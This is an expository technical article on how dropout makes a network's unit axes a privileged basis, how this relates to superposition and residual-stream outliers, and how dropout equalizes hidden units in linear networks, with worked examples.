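# How dropout affects privileged bases, redundancy and reliance on single units

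## Units, directions and the dropout procedure

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each training step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network trained on few examples to do well on those examples and badly on new ones. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Dropout* (2014), with tests on images, speech, text and genetic data. The method became standard in image classifiers and in the first transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Language model developers have since largely stopped using it in pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk text. Liu and colleagues found in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*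 (2025) that it hurts performance when a model is trained on its text only once.

Dropout also affects how a network arranges information internally. This effect depends on dropout acting on individual units, which are only one of many ways to divide up what a layer computes.

### Units, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, and each entry is the activation of one unit, or neuron. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the previous layer's activations by learned weights, adds up the products and usually applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

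The activation vector of a two-unit layer is a point in a plane, with unit 1 along the horizontal axis and unit 2 along the vertical. Any other line through the origin is also a direction in this space and corresponds to a weighted combination of the units. Along the rising diagonal, for instance, both activations increase together. A layer with 512 units has 512 unit axes and infinitely many other directions.

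A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout in an image. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, model each feature as a direction. Each feature that is present adds a step along its direction to the activation vector. A fair amount of evidence supports this hypothesis, but Elhage and colleagues admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

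Suppose a two-unit layer represents "fur" along unit 1 and "wheels" along unit 2. An image with fur at strength 3 and wheels at strength 1 produces the vector (3, 1). A unit in the next layer can recover the strength of fur with the weights (1, 0), since 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.

If we rotate the layer's activation space by 45 degrees, the fur direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), the wheels direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the activation vector for the same image becomes (1.41, 2.83). If we also rotate the next layer's weights, from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), the output is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 1 + 2 = 3. This is the same output as before the rotation, although every activation in the layer has changed.

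Elhage and colleagues describe a small model whose output depends on its weight matrix W only through the product WᵀW. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves this product unchanged because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so the model is rotation-invariant. Asking what its unit 1 represents makes little sense, since there is a model with the same outputs in which unit 1 represents something else.

A ReLU on the layer removes this freedom. An image with only wheels, at strength 1, gives the vector (0, 1) in the original arrangement, which the ReLU does not change. In the rotated arrangement it gives (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). The weights for fur and for wheels then both give 0.5, when they should give 0 and 1. The unit axes are now a privileged basis, which is Elhage and colleagues' term for a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from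 rotated ones. A privileged basis does not guarantee that features will be axis-aligned, meaning that they lie along single units.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic units are common. Lawrence Chan's 2024 post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* collects examples, including neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues take such findings as a reason not to treat single neurons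 as a network's natural parts.

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. Two features can be at right angles in two dimensions. A third cannot be at right angles to both, so activating it also registers as a small or negative amount of the others, which is called interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more than two. With five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour.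 A ReLU at the output with a slightly negative offset can remove small errors like these. Larger errors arise only when several features occur together, which seldom happens if all of them are rare.

A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition, although superposition always makes some units polysemantic. In the fur-and-wheels layer after the 45-degree rotation, unit 2 has an activation of 0.71 for fur and 0.71 for wheels, so it is polysemantic. But the layer still holds its two features at right angles in two dimensions, with no interference, and rotating it back gives each feature its own unit. If the layer held five features in two dimensions, no rotation could give each feature its own unit.

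Chan's post gives a less artificial case. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers x and y using units that respond to x + y and x − y. Each unit then looks like a mixture, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chan had no example of polysemanticity without superposition from a real model, and thought that superposition probably explains a substantial share of what researchers observe. The distinction still matters for dropout, because units could look cleaner either because features have turned towards the unit axes or because the network stores fewer of them.

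### The dropout procedure

Let p be the dropout rate, the chance that a unit is off in a given training step, and let θ = 1 − p be the keep probability. (Srivastava and colleagues use the letter p for the keep probability, which causes some confusion.) For each training example, dropout on a layer works as follows:

1. Compute the layer's activation vector in the usual way.
2. Draw a mask with one entry per unit. Each entry is 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability p, independently of the others.
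3. Multiply the activation vector by the mask, entry by entry, so that the dropped units become zero.
4. Multiply the result by 1/θ and pass it to the next layer.
5. Compute the error and adjust the weights of this thinned network. The weights into and out of a dropped unit receive no adjustment from this example.

The next example gets a fresh mask. With the activation vector (3, 1) and p = 0.5, four masks are possible, all equally likely:

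| Mask | After zeroing | After multiplying by 1/θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The rescaling is meant to make the last column average to (3, 1), the vector without dropout. At test time the network uses all its units without rescaling, and the next layer receives activations of the size it received, on average, during training.

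In the original procedure, Hinton and colleagues omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 during training and halved the outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava and colleagues extended this to any keep probability θ, multiplying the weights by θ at test time. They noted that dividing the retained activations by θ during training has the same effect if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted to match. This training-time version, often called inverted dropout, is now the usual one. In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) write the mask and the rescaling together as a diagonal matrix whose entries are either 0 or 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of dropping a unit. A diagonal matrix scales or erases each axis separately without mixing axes, so this notation shows that dropout operates on units.

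A network with n units subject to dropout has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions. Even when the average activation is matched, the full network only approximates the average of their predictions, because later layers are nonlinear. The approximation is good, though. Srivastava and colleagues averaged the predictions of sampled thinned networks on handwritten digits, and needed about 50 samples to match the full network's error rate. The improvement from further samples was well within the statistical noise.

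Dropout was meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only when particular other units are present. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, summarize the early advice as keeping each unit with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Their analysis of a simplified two-layer network suggests that the best value depends on the data, and that dropout helps more when the training labels are noisier.

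### Where dropout sits in a network

In a multilayer perceptron, where every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, dropout usually follows each hidden layer and can also act on the input. To classify handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues kept hidden units with probability 0.5 and input pixels with probability 0.8. Their network misclassified 1.35% of test images, against about 1.60% for the best comparable network without dropout.

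A convolutional network applies each of its small filters at every position of an image, producing a grid of activations for each filter, called a feature map or channel. Studies of such networks generally count a whole feature map as one unit. Depending on the variant of dropout, a single mask entry covers either the whole map or just one position in it. Convolutional layers normally get milder dropout than the fully connected layers that follow them. On photographs of house numbers, Srivastava and colleagues used keep probabilities of 0.9 for the input, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 for the three convolutional layers, and 0.5 for the two fully connected layers. The error rate fell from 3.95% without dropout to 3.02% with dropout in the fully connected layers alone, and to 2.55% with dropout throughout.

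Transformers have more places where dropout can be applied. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding, then updates that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small multilayer perceptron applied to each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector.

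*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes applying dropout to the output of each sub-layer, just before it is added to the sub-layer's input, and to the embeddings after position information has been added. The base model uses a dropout rate of 0.1. In this scheme, the masks apply to vectors with 512 entries, and the 2,048 ReLU hidden units inside each feed-forward sub-layer have no mask of their own.

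Later descriptions add a third place for dropout. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a textbook treatment, includes dropout on the attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws from the others. A mask there removes links between tokens without switching off any units. Agrawal and colleagues also consider dropout inside the feed-forward part and on the intermediate vectors from which the model computes attention. So knowing that a transformer "uses dropout" is not enough to determine which units, if any, were switched off.

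### Ablation

Researchers ablate a unit in a trained network by fixing its activation at a constant, usually zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. This resembles applying a dropout mask, but the experimenter chooses the unit and the weights are not updated afterward. Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the activation vector's component along that direction.

In the original arrangement of the two-unit layer, the vector is (3, 1), and ablating unit 1 removes the fur and leaves the wheels at strength 1. In the rotated arrangement, the vector is (1.41, 2.83), and ablating unit 2 leaves (1.41, 0). The next layer then computes 1 for fur instead of 3, and −1 for wheels instead of 1. If the fur direction is ablated instead, (−0.71, 0.71) remains, and the next layer computes 0 for fur and the correct 1 for wheels. The two networks behaved identically before ablation,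 but losing a single unit harms them differently.

Dropout randomly ablates units throughout training, while the weights can still adapt, and it is not obvious which arrangement of features this favours. Does it align features with units, or only make the unit axes special? Do networks trained with dropout store the same information in several units, and if so, can they represent fewer features? How fast does their performance fall as an experimenter ablates more units? Now that language models mostly omit dropout from pretraining, should researchers expect anything different when they examine those models' neurons?

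## Why dropout singles out the unit axes

### What makes a basis privileged

A privileged basis can be defined exactly in terms of the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. With dropout, this is the average error over both the training examples and the random masks. Suppose we rotate one layer's incoming weights by Q (counting reflections as rotations) and its outgoing weights to match. In a linear layer, this turns the activation vector h into Qh and each readout w, the weights a later unit applies to the layer's activations, into Qw. The objective is rotation-invariant at that layer if no such rotation changes its value, whatever the weights. Otherwise, some directions are special, and the rotations that always leave the objective unchanged determine which ones. If those rotations only swap or reverse unit axes, the units form the privileged basis.

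The definition has to refer to training. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) instead tests which transformations of a layer's activations leave the finished network's accuracy unchanged. That test would miss the effect of dropout in a linear network. Dropout masks aren't applied at test time, so the finished network gives the same outputs after any matched rotation, even if that rotation would have changed its training objective.

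A privileged basis does not imply that features align with the units or that a person can interpret the units, though people often conflate these claims. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) shows that in the smallest linear case, a network with one input, one output and two hidden units, dropout makes the axes privileged but puts every best solution on a diagonal, as far from the axes as possible. A direction can also coincide with a single unit without meaning anything to a person, as may be the case for the outlier coordinates of language models, described below.

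### The noise that dropout adds

Dropout multiplies each activation hᵢ by bᵢ/θ, where bᵢ is the unit's mask entry and θ the keep probability. A mask entry has variance θ(1 − θ), so the variance of the noisy activation is

hᵢ² × θ(1 − θ)/θ² = hᵢ² × (1 − θ)/θ = λhᵢ²

where λ = p/(1 − p) is the dropout strength. A dropout rate of 0.5 gives λ = 1, and a rate of 0.1 gives λ ≈ 0.11. Different units have independent mask entries, so their noise is uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, is therefore λ·diag(h₁², h₂², ...).

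A linear readout computes the weighted sum w·h. Dropout gives this sum a variance of λ Σ wᵢ²hᵢ². If the target is y and the error is squared, the expected error is

(y − w·h)² + λ Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

The first term is the error without dropout, which matched rotations do not change. The second is a penalty that dropout adds. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derived this penalty for dropout on the inputs of regression models, where the calculation is the same. The penalty is exact for squared error. For a model that predicts the probability q of a yes-or-no outcome, they obtained a close approximation in which each example's penalty is multiplied by q(1 − q), so noise adds the largest penalty when the model is unsure.

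Renumbering the units only reorders the terms of the sum Σ wᵢ²hᵢ², and flipping a unit's sign doesn't change its term because wᵢ and hᵢ are squared. Other rotations can change the sum. The table compares a signal of strength 1 on a single unit with the same signal after a 45-degree rotation.

| | h = w = (1, 0) | h = w = (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readout without dropout | 1 | 1 |
| Noise covariance | λ·diag(1, 0) | λ·diag(½, ½) |
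| Variance of the readout | λ | λ/2 |
| Possible readouts at p = 0.5 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0, 1 or 2, with chances ¼, ½ and ¼ |

Dropout adds a total variance of λ to the activation vector in both arrangements. On a single unit, all of this noise lies along the readout direction. After the rotation, half of it lies at right angles to the readout and has no effect.

The only rotations that never change the dropout noise are those that just swap units or reverse their signs. If unit j alone carries a signal of strength 1, with a matching readout, the noise is λ. After a rotation Q, the noise is λ times the sum of the fourth powers of the entries in column j of Q. Since the squares of those entries add up to 1, the noise stays at λ only if one entry is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. For the noise never to change, this must hold for every column, so Q can only swap units and reverse their signs.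 The unit axes are special because the mask acts along them. Rahmani and Atia (2017), in *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization*, apply masks along the axes of any chosen basis, with ordinary dropout as one special case.

### Hard cases for the definition

Noise applied unit by unit doesn't necessarily privilege the units. For example, adding independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each activation gives a covariance of σ² times the identity matrix. A readout then receives noise with variance σ² Σ wᵢ², which depends only on the length of w, and both columns of the table would show σ². Dropout differs because the noise on each unit grows with that unit's activation. It also matters that dropout masks each unit independently. If the whole layer shared a single mask entry, the readout noise would have variance λ(w·h)², which no rotation changes.

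Dropout can also lose its dependence on the axes by coincidence. If all units are uncorrelated and have the same average squared activation, the average readout noise is again proportional to Σ wᵢ². Wager and colleagues note that dropout in linear regression reduces to this ordinary penalty on squared weights once the inputs are scaled to the same size. The definition excludes these special cases by requiring invariance for all weights.

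In a ReLU layer the units are already privileged. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) traces this kind of privilege to functions that act on each entry separately, which typically leave only the freedom to reorder the units. Dropout also allows reordering, so adding it to a ReLU layer singles out no new axes. But it does make some arrangements work better than others. Both arrangements in the table have only non-negative activations, so a ReLU passes them unchanged, and without dropout the network works equally well with either. Dropout puts twice as much noise on the readout in the first. A yes-or-no definition of privilege does not capture this difference, and in ReLU networks the effect of dropout only shows up in comparisons between training with and without it.

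Most of a transformer's architecture favors no particular set of axes in the residual stream, the running vector for each token. Every attention and feed-forward part reads from the stream and writes to it through learned matrices, which can absorb any rotation. Dropout in the original transformer breaks this symmetry because it applies its masks to the stream's individual coordinates.

### Outliers in the residual stream

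Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If nothing privileged the stream's coordinates, a feature's direction would be arbitrary and its strength would spread over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers, which they defined as values with a magnitude above 6.

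To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's activation vector, it is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The entries of a random direction in a large space behave like draws from a Gaussian, and so do the entries of a sum of features with random directions. A stream with no privileged basis should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, and a higher value is evidence of a privileged basis. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

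They point out that a kurtosis of 3 does not prove the absence of privilege. Suppose that training with dropout spread every feature evenly over all the units, each with its own pattern of plus and minus signs. That would be a strong effect of a privileged basis, but a sum of many such features would still have nearly Gaussian entries, and so a kurtosis near 3. The kurtosis test is therefore good at detecting features concentrated on a few units but poor at detecting features spread evenly over all of them.

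Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- **Layer normalization.** This operation rescales the stream before each part reads it. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and has a separate learned scale for each one. A version with no subtraction and one shared scale, which is rotation-invariant, performed just as well, but the heavy tails remained.
- **Rounding errors in the forward pass.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the weights of the trained model barely changed its error.
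- **Rounding errors during training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computation. When each read and write had its own rotation, only slight tails appeared.

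By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the problem rotates each step. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this makes every weight move by about the same amount. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step has the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates, so the two runs differ from the first step. Adam can therefore privilege the units even if the objective is rotation-invariant, and the definition of a privileged basis has to cover the update rule as well. They called their conclusion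 provisional, since some unidentified mechanism could also be at work.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) directly compared models of 130 million parameters trained with different optimizers. One optimizer was OrthoAdam, their variant of Adam, which rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, computes the running averages in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

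| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (averages squared gradients only) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam result is the most informative, because SGD differs from Adam in speed and training length as well as in its treatment of the axes. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's speed and changes only the basis in which it computes its averages, yet the outliers disappear. Kaul and colleagues observe that outliers occur in the same coordinates whatever the input, and suggest that these coordinates represent no meaningful feature of the text.

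Adam is only part of the explanation. All five models also had a modified attention formula and a normalization layer with one shared scale. When Kaul and colleagues restored either standard attention or separate scales, kurtosis rose to between 188 and 381 even with OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues had removed the separate scales but kept Adam, so their test could not show whether the scales were a second cause. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute outliers partly to normalization. Using Adam throughout, they found large outliers even when the normalization layers had no learned scales, and much smaller ones in a redesigned transformer without normalization layers. Normalization without learned scales is rotation-invariant, so it can enlarge outliers but cannot determine which axes they fall on.

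Later work tends to drop these qualifications. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make networks easier to compress, takes as established that the extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimization. Adam's preference for certain axes may still help training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the space in which Adam works makes transformers train worse, though it hardly affects ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier.

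### Whether dropout contributed

Elhage and colleagues do not mention dropout, and they describe layer normalization as the one notable operation in a standard transformer's forward pass that depends on the basis. That would not be true of a model with dropout masks on its residual stream. Kaul and colleagues do not mention dropout in their training details either. Their comparison of optimizers still holds if they used the same dropout setting in every run. If that setting included dropout, the values near 3 suggest that dropout does not produce outliers by itself.

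He and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained language models of 125 million parameters using Adam, with and without dropout. Removing dropout raised the average kurtosis of the stream from 25.6 to 46.7 in a standard transformer, from 4.5 to 28.8 in one with modified attention, and from 3.6 to 7.1 in their own design without normalization layers. Their kurtosis measure compares the typical size of each unit's activations over many tokens and equals 1 when all units are equally active, so the Gaussian benchmark of 3 does not apply. They give no margin of error for these values, but in all three designs activity was less concentrated on a few units with dropout than without it.

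A result from *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* fits poorly with the idea that dropout reduces outliers. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, and outliers make it harder because they stretch the range those bits must cover. If dropout reduces outliers, models trained with more dropout should lose less performance when quantized. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained 6-billion-parameter models with dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, and the models with more dropout lost more performance when quantized to 8 bits. But quantization is an indirect measure of outliers, and they found no clear relation between the number of outlier coordinates and the damage from quantization. The kurtosis comparison is better evidence on this point.

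### Towards the axes or away from them

Adam and dropout can privilege the same axes of a residual stream, but Adam concentrates activity on a few of them, while dropout seems to spread it more evenly. Knowing that a basis is privileged is therefore not enough to predict how features will be distributed across its axes.

Even for dropout alone, the answer depends on what the network has to compute. In the table above, spreading one signal over two units halved its noise, but with two features there is a trade-off. For the vector (3, 1) in the fur-and-wheels layer of the previous section, the noise variance is 9λ for the reading of fur and λ for the reading of wheels. After the 45-degree rotation, it is 5λ for both. The total is 10λ either way, so dropout favours neither arrangement if errors in the two readings matter equally. The aligned arrangement is better if errors about wheels count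 four times as much, with a weighted total of 13λ against 25λ, while the rotated one is better if errors about fur count four times as much, at 25λ against 37λ.

These comparisons hold the strength of each feature fixed, but training can also rescale features. When rescaling is allowed, the best solutions in the linear networks that Mianjy and colleagues analyse always give every hidden unit the same product of incoming and outgoing weight norms.

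## How dropout balances hidden units in linear networks

A linear network has no activation functions, so its output is a matrix multiplied by its input. Many different arrangements of weights produce the same matrix, but with dropout some of them have a lower average loss than others. For squared error and a single hidden layer, there is an exact formula for the average effect of dropout, and we can use it to work out the best arrangements.

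### One feature shared by several units

Suppose a network with r hidden units has to reproduce a single number x, whose average square over the inputs is 1. Unit i multiplies x by an incoming weight vᵢ and then by an outgoing weight uᵢ, so it contributes uᵢvᵢx to the output. Dropout adds noise to each contribution, with a variance of λ times the contribution's square.

If one unit contributes all of x, the penalty is λ. If all r units contribute equally, each contributes x/r and the penalty is r × λ/r² = λ/r. Uneven shares increase the penalty. For example, two units that contribute 80% and 20% have a penalty of 0.68λ, compared with 0.5λ if they contribute equally. Each unit has its own mask entry, so the errors of different units partly cancel, like the errors of independent measurements in an average.

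The network can lower the penalty further by making its output smaller than the target x. If the output is sx, the expected loss with r hidden units is (1 − s)² + (λ/r)s², which is lowest at s = r/(r + λ). At a dropout rate of 0.5, the best s is 0.5 with one hidden unit, 0.67 with two and 0.91 with ten. Each extra copy of the unit therefore makes the output more accurate, although one unit would be enough without dropout.

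### The penalty for a whole network

Mianjy and colleagues analyse a network with many inputs and outputs. Hidden unit i has a vector of incoming weights vᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights uᵢ. These vectors are the columns of the matrices V and U, so the network computes UVᵀx. Its target is Mx for some matrix M. The inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Summing the penalty λ Σ wᵢ²hᵢ² from the previous section over all outputs gives λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²hᵢ², where hᵢ = vᵢ·x is the activation of unit i. Because the inputs are whitened, the average of hᵢ² over the inputs is ‖vᵢ‖².

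The expected dropout loss is therefore

‖M − UVᵀ‖² + λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

The first term, the sum of the squared entries of M − UVᵀ, equals the average squared error without dropout. As before, a matched rotation of the hidden layer leaves this term unchanged but can change the second term, the penalty. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither term. The penalty therefore depends on the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ for each unit, which Mianjy and colleagues use to measure the unit's importance.

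### Why the best networks are equalized

Write cᵢ for the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ cᵢ² ≥ (Σ cᵢ)²/r

with equality only if all the cᵢ are the same. For a given total, the penalty is thus lowest when every unit has the same product of norms, which is what Mianjy and colleagues call an equalized network.

The total itself also has a lower limit, which depends only on what the network computes. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output, with a strength called its singular value. The directions of different channels are at right angles. The nuclear norm of the matrix, written ‖UVᵀ‖*, is the sum of these strengths. Hidden unit i on its own computes the matrix uᵢvᵢᵀ, which has a single channel of strength cᵢ. Since UVᵀ is the sum of these one-unit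 matrices, the triangle inequality gives Σ cᵢ ≥ ‖UVᵀ‖*. Combining the two inequalities,

λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² ≥ (λ/r)‖UVᵀ‖*²

Mianjy and colleagues prove that some arrangement of weights reaches this limit for every matrix the network can compute. Their construction has three steps:

1. Decompose UVᵀ into its channels.
2. Give each channel its own unit, and divide its strength evenly between incoming and outgoing weights. For a channel of strength 3, both weight vectors get length √3.
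3. Rotate the hidden layer until all units have weight vectors of the same length.

A suitable rotation always exists. An equal mixture of all the channels has the average strength, so one can assign it to the first unit and repeat the procedure for the remaining units. The penalty of any network that isn't equalized can therefore be lowered without changing the network's output, so every global minimum of the dropout loss is equalized and has a penalty of (λ/r)‖UVᵀ‖*².

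### A target with strengths 3 and 1

Suppose the target has two channels. The first output should be three times the first input, and the second output should equal the second input. A network with two hidden units can fit this target exactly with one channel per unit. The products of norms are then 3 and 1, and the penalty is (9 + 1)λ = 10λ. After a 45-degree rotation, both products are 2, and the penalty falls to (4 + 4)λ = 8λ.

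The table shows where the saving comes from. It gives the average squared error for each mask at p = 0.5, where λ = 1 and all four masks are equally likely.

| Units left on | One channel per unit | After the 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Unit 1 only | 10 | 6 |
| Unit 2 only | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

With one channel per unit, dropping a unit removes one output completely, and the rescaling doubles the other. In the rotated network, the remaining unit still makes each output depend correctly on its own input. The only error is crosstalk, meaning that each output also responds to the other's input.

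The rotation lowers the penalty only if the strengths are evenly divided between incoming and outgoing weights. In the fur-and-wheels example in the previous section, the readouts had length 1 and the activations carried all the strength, so the same rotation left the total noise at 10λ. The corresponding network here is equalized, since both units have products of √5, but its penalty is still 10λ. Equalization is therefore not sufficient for a global minimum, although it is necessary.

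### Shrinking strong features and dropping weak ones

An exact fit is not the best solution under dropout. Call the target's singular values σᵢ and the strengths that the network gives to the same channels sᵢ. In the best arrangement for given strengths, the loss is

Σ (σᵢ − sᵢ)² + (λ/r)(Σ sᵢ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives sᵢ = σᵢ − (λ/r) Σ sⱼ for every channel that the network keeps. The amount subtracted is the same for all of them. If the network keeps ρ channels and their average strength in the target is κ, adding up these equations gives a threshold of

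λρκ/(r + λρ)

The network subtracts this threshold from every channel's strength and drops any channel whose strength would fall to zero or below. ρ is the largest number of channels that can be kept with the weakest still above the threshold.

Consider a network with two hidden units, p = 0.5, and channels of strengths 3 and 1. Keeping both channels would give a threshold of 4/(2 + 2) = 1, which the weaker channel does not exceed, so ρ = 1. The threshold is then 3/(2 + 1) = 1, and the network keeps only the stronger channel, at strength 2, with both units carrying it equally. The total loss is 4, made up of 1 for the error on the stronger channel, 1 for omitting the weaker channel, and 2²/2 = 2 for the penalty. If each unit had to carry a separate channel, the best strengths would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the loss would be 5.

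| Dropout rate | Threshold | Best strengths | Loss | Best strengths, one channel per unit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 and 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 4 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 and 0 | 7 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 8 |

With one channel per unit, dropout multiplies each channel's strength by the keep probability and never removes a channel completely. When channels share units, dropout subtracts the same amount from each channel's strength, so weak channels can disappear. In this example, the weaker channel remains only at dropout rates below 0.5.

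### What equalization leaves undecided

If both strengths are equal, the dropout penalty is the same for the aligned and rotated arrangements. With strengths 2 and 2, one channel per unit gives a penalty of (4 + 4)λ = 8λ, and so does every rotation of that arrangement, provided that incoming and outgoing weights share the strength evenly.

With more units, some channels can be aligned while others are not. If the target has strengths 3, 2 and 2, and the network has four hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the threshold is 7/(4 + 3) = 1, so the best strengths are 2, 1 and 1. One optimal network spreads all three channels evenly over all four units. Another divides the channel of strength 2 between two units and gives each weaker channel a unit of its own. In both networks, every product of norms is 1 and the loss is 7.

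Equalization determines how much each unit contributes in total, but not always which features the unit mixes. In linear networks, dropout guarantees neither monosemantic units nor polysemantic ones, but it prevents a feature much stronger than the rest from occupying a single unit.

### Whether training finds these solutions

Autoencoders are networks trained to reproduce their input. Mianjy and colleagues examine whether training reaches an optimal arrangement in autoencoders that use the same weights into and out of each hidden unit. They show that all local minima are equalized, however small the dropout rate, because a small rotation at any non-equalized point can move some weight from a larger unit to a smaller one and reduce the loss.

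They also show that for small enough λ, every local minimum is global and gradient descent can escape all other stationary points. But their condition on λ holds exactly when the optimum keeps as many channels as there are hidden units. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, it requires λ < 1, or a dropout rate below 0.5. It never holds if the network has more hidden units than the target has channels. Mianjy and colleagues say that the condition is sufficient but that they do not know whether it is necessary.

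Their simulations cover cases outside this guarantee. They trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units on a random linear target whose singular values decayed exponentially. They used λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to dropout rates of about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5, and averaged over 50 runs. The loss converged to the theoretical optimum at both widths. The variance of the products ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ across units fell steadily towards zero, faster for larger λ.

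These experiments used whitened Gaussian inputs and a noiseless linear target, which satisfy the theory's assumptions. They show that gradient descent with random masks can find the predicted solutions. The variance of the products is zero for every equalized arrangement, so it does not show how individual features were distributed over the units.

### Why a fixed dropout rate does not limit width

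In *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) studied how to approximate a given matrix by a product UVᵀ, with dropout applied to matching columns of U and V. Each pair of columns corresponds to a hidden unit. The penalty is the same sum of products of squared norms, but it needs no whitening because the problem has no inputs.

Suppose we duplicate every column and divide all entries by √2. The product UVᵀ is unchanged. There are twice as many columns, but each has a quarter of its former penalty, so the total penalty is halved. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as we like. A fixed dropout rate therefore does not limit the size of the factorization, and a companion paper, *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017), concludes that it promotes large factorizations.

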